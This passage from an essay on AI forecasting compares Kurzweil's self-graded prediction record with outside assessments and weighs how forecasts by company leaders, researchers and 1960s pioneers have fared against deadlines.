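Kurzweil's own scores for his predictions are the highest. Early in 2010 he told a critic that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. By October he was counting 147 predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong, and claimed 86% accuracy overall.

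For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the predictions in the same book into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged them. They marked 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, marking 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse in a repeat of the exercise, with about half of the judgements "false" rather than "weakly false".

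Some of the difference comes from how people interpret the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. He insisted that they were, because most image sensors and most chips with microscopic moving parts were made with vertical stacking. IEEE Spectrum replied that three-dimensional chips were still a niche product, and cited a forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015. Kurzweil also counted predictions as essentially correct if they were a few years late, since he had made them for whole decades. By that rule, a machine that passed the Turing test in 2032 would make his 2029 date essentially correct, although he would have lost his bet with Mitchell Kapor.

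A forecaster's score also depends on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked these as two predictions, one false and one true. The true one was easy to get right, but counting it separately raised the score for the pair to 50%.

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his failures. One had listed three correct predictions and five false ones, and ignored the rest. The complaint is reasonable, and remembering only Legg's forecast of 2025 would be the opposite mistake. But Kurzweil rated his own predictions far more generously than either group of outsiders did, so his confidence is a poor guide to how often he is right.

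Even the outsiders' 30% to 42% is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how a sensible person would have scored on the same questions. Holden Karnofsky, who compared the records of several science fiction writers on his blog Cold Takes, found no clear numerical line between a good record and a bad one. A reader of Armstrong's results noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware and biology. If that holds, it slightly supports his 2029 date, though it is surprising because he based his method on hardware.

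### Does the recent pattern apply to 2005?

The people closest to the technology seem to have made the most accurate recent forecasts. In the 18 months that Todd reviewed, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts underestimated progress and superforecasters and the public underestimated it more. Todd also reviewed his own forecasts, including one that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but AI reached 94% by September.

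Academics failed most clearly in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054, but Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027, for a logarithmic score of −3.8. However, he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

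How well company leaders' forecasts did depends on how strictly they are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions strictly by their deadlines, had settled five by August 2026 and counted only one as a hit. The misses included forecasts that AI would write 90% of code, and be smarter than any human, by the end of 2025. Under strict deadlines, a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Todd more leniently allowed the leaders up to three times as long as they had said.

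Another approach is to measure the pace of events against a dated scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027, and later revised this to about 75%. This would be a bad way to correct Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, because spending on AI grew so much that cheap computing was no longer what mattered most. By coincidence, computing per dollar also grew at about 75% of his schedule between 2005 and 2023, measured in doublings. Stretching the 24 years he allowed for the test by the same proportion would move his date from 2029 to 2037.

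Todd's rule for company leaders can also be applied to the developers of 2005, by multiplying their waiting times by up to three. Voss expected his own company to succeed within three to six years, so even the extended deadline passed at the end of 2023. His ten years for the whole field would become up to 30, ending in 2035, and Goertzel's three to eight years would extend to 2029. The last two forecasts could still come true with the extra time, but that doesn't make them good forecasts, since almost any forecast could come true with that much extra time.

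Company leaders could also be expected to do better in 2025 than in 2005, because they had working systems, measured trends and models they had not yet released, and were mostly looking a year or two ahead. Voss and Goertzel had designs they hadn't finished testing, and were predicting what would happen when they did. Todd's 18 months were also unusually favourable to optimists, because the faster progress since 2024 continued, which he had been unsure about in early 2025. If it had stopped, the same leaders would have looked much worse.

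That is roughly what happened in the 1960s, when the leaders of the field were again the optimists. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Moravec claimed that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, was one of the people who judged the situation best. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field and thought it largely correct about the methods of the time, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that he would have found it convincing in 1965, but couldn't be sure, because he read it already knowing what happened over the next fifty years.
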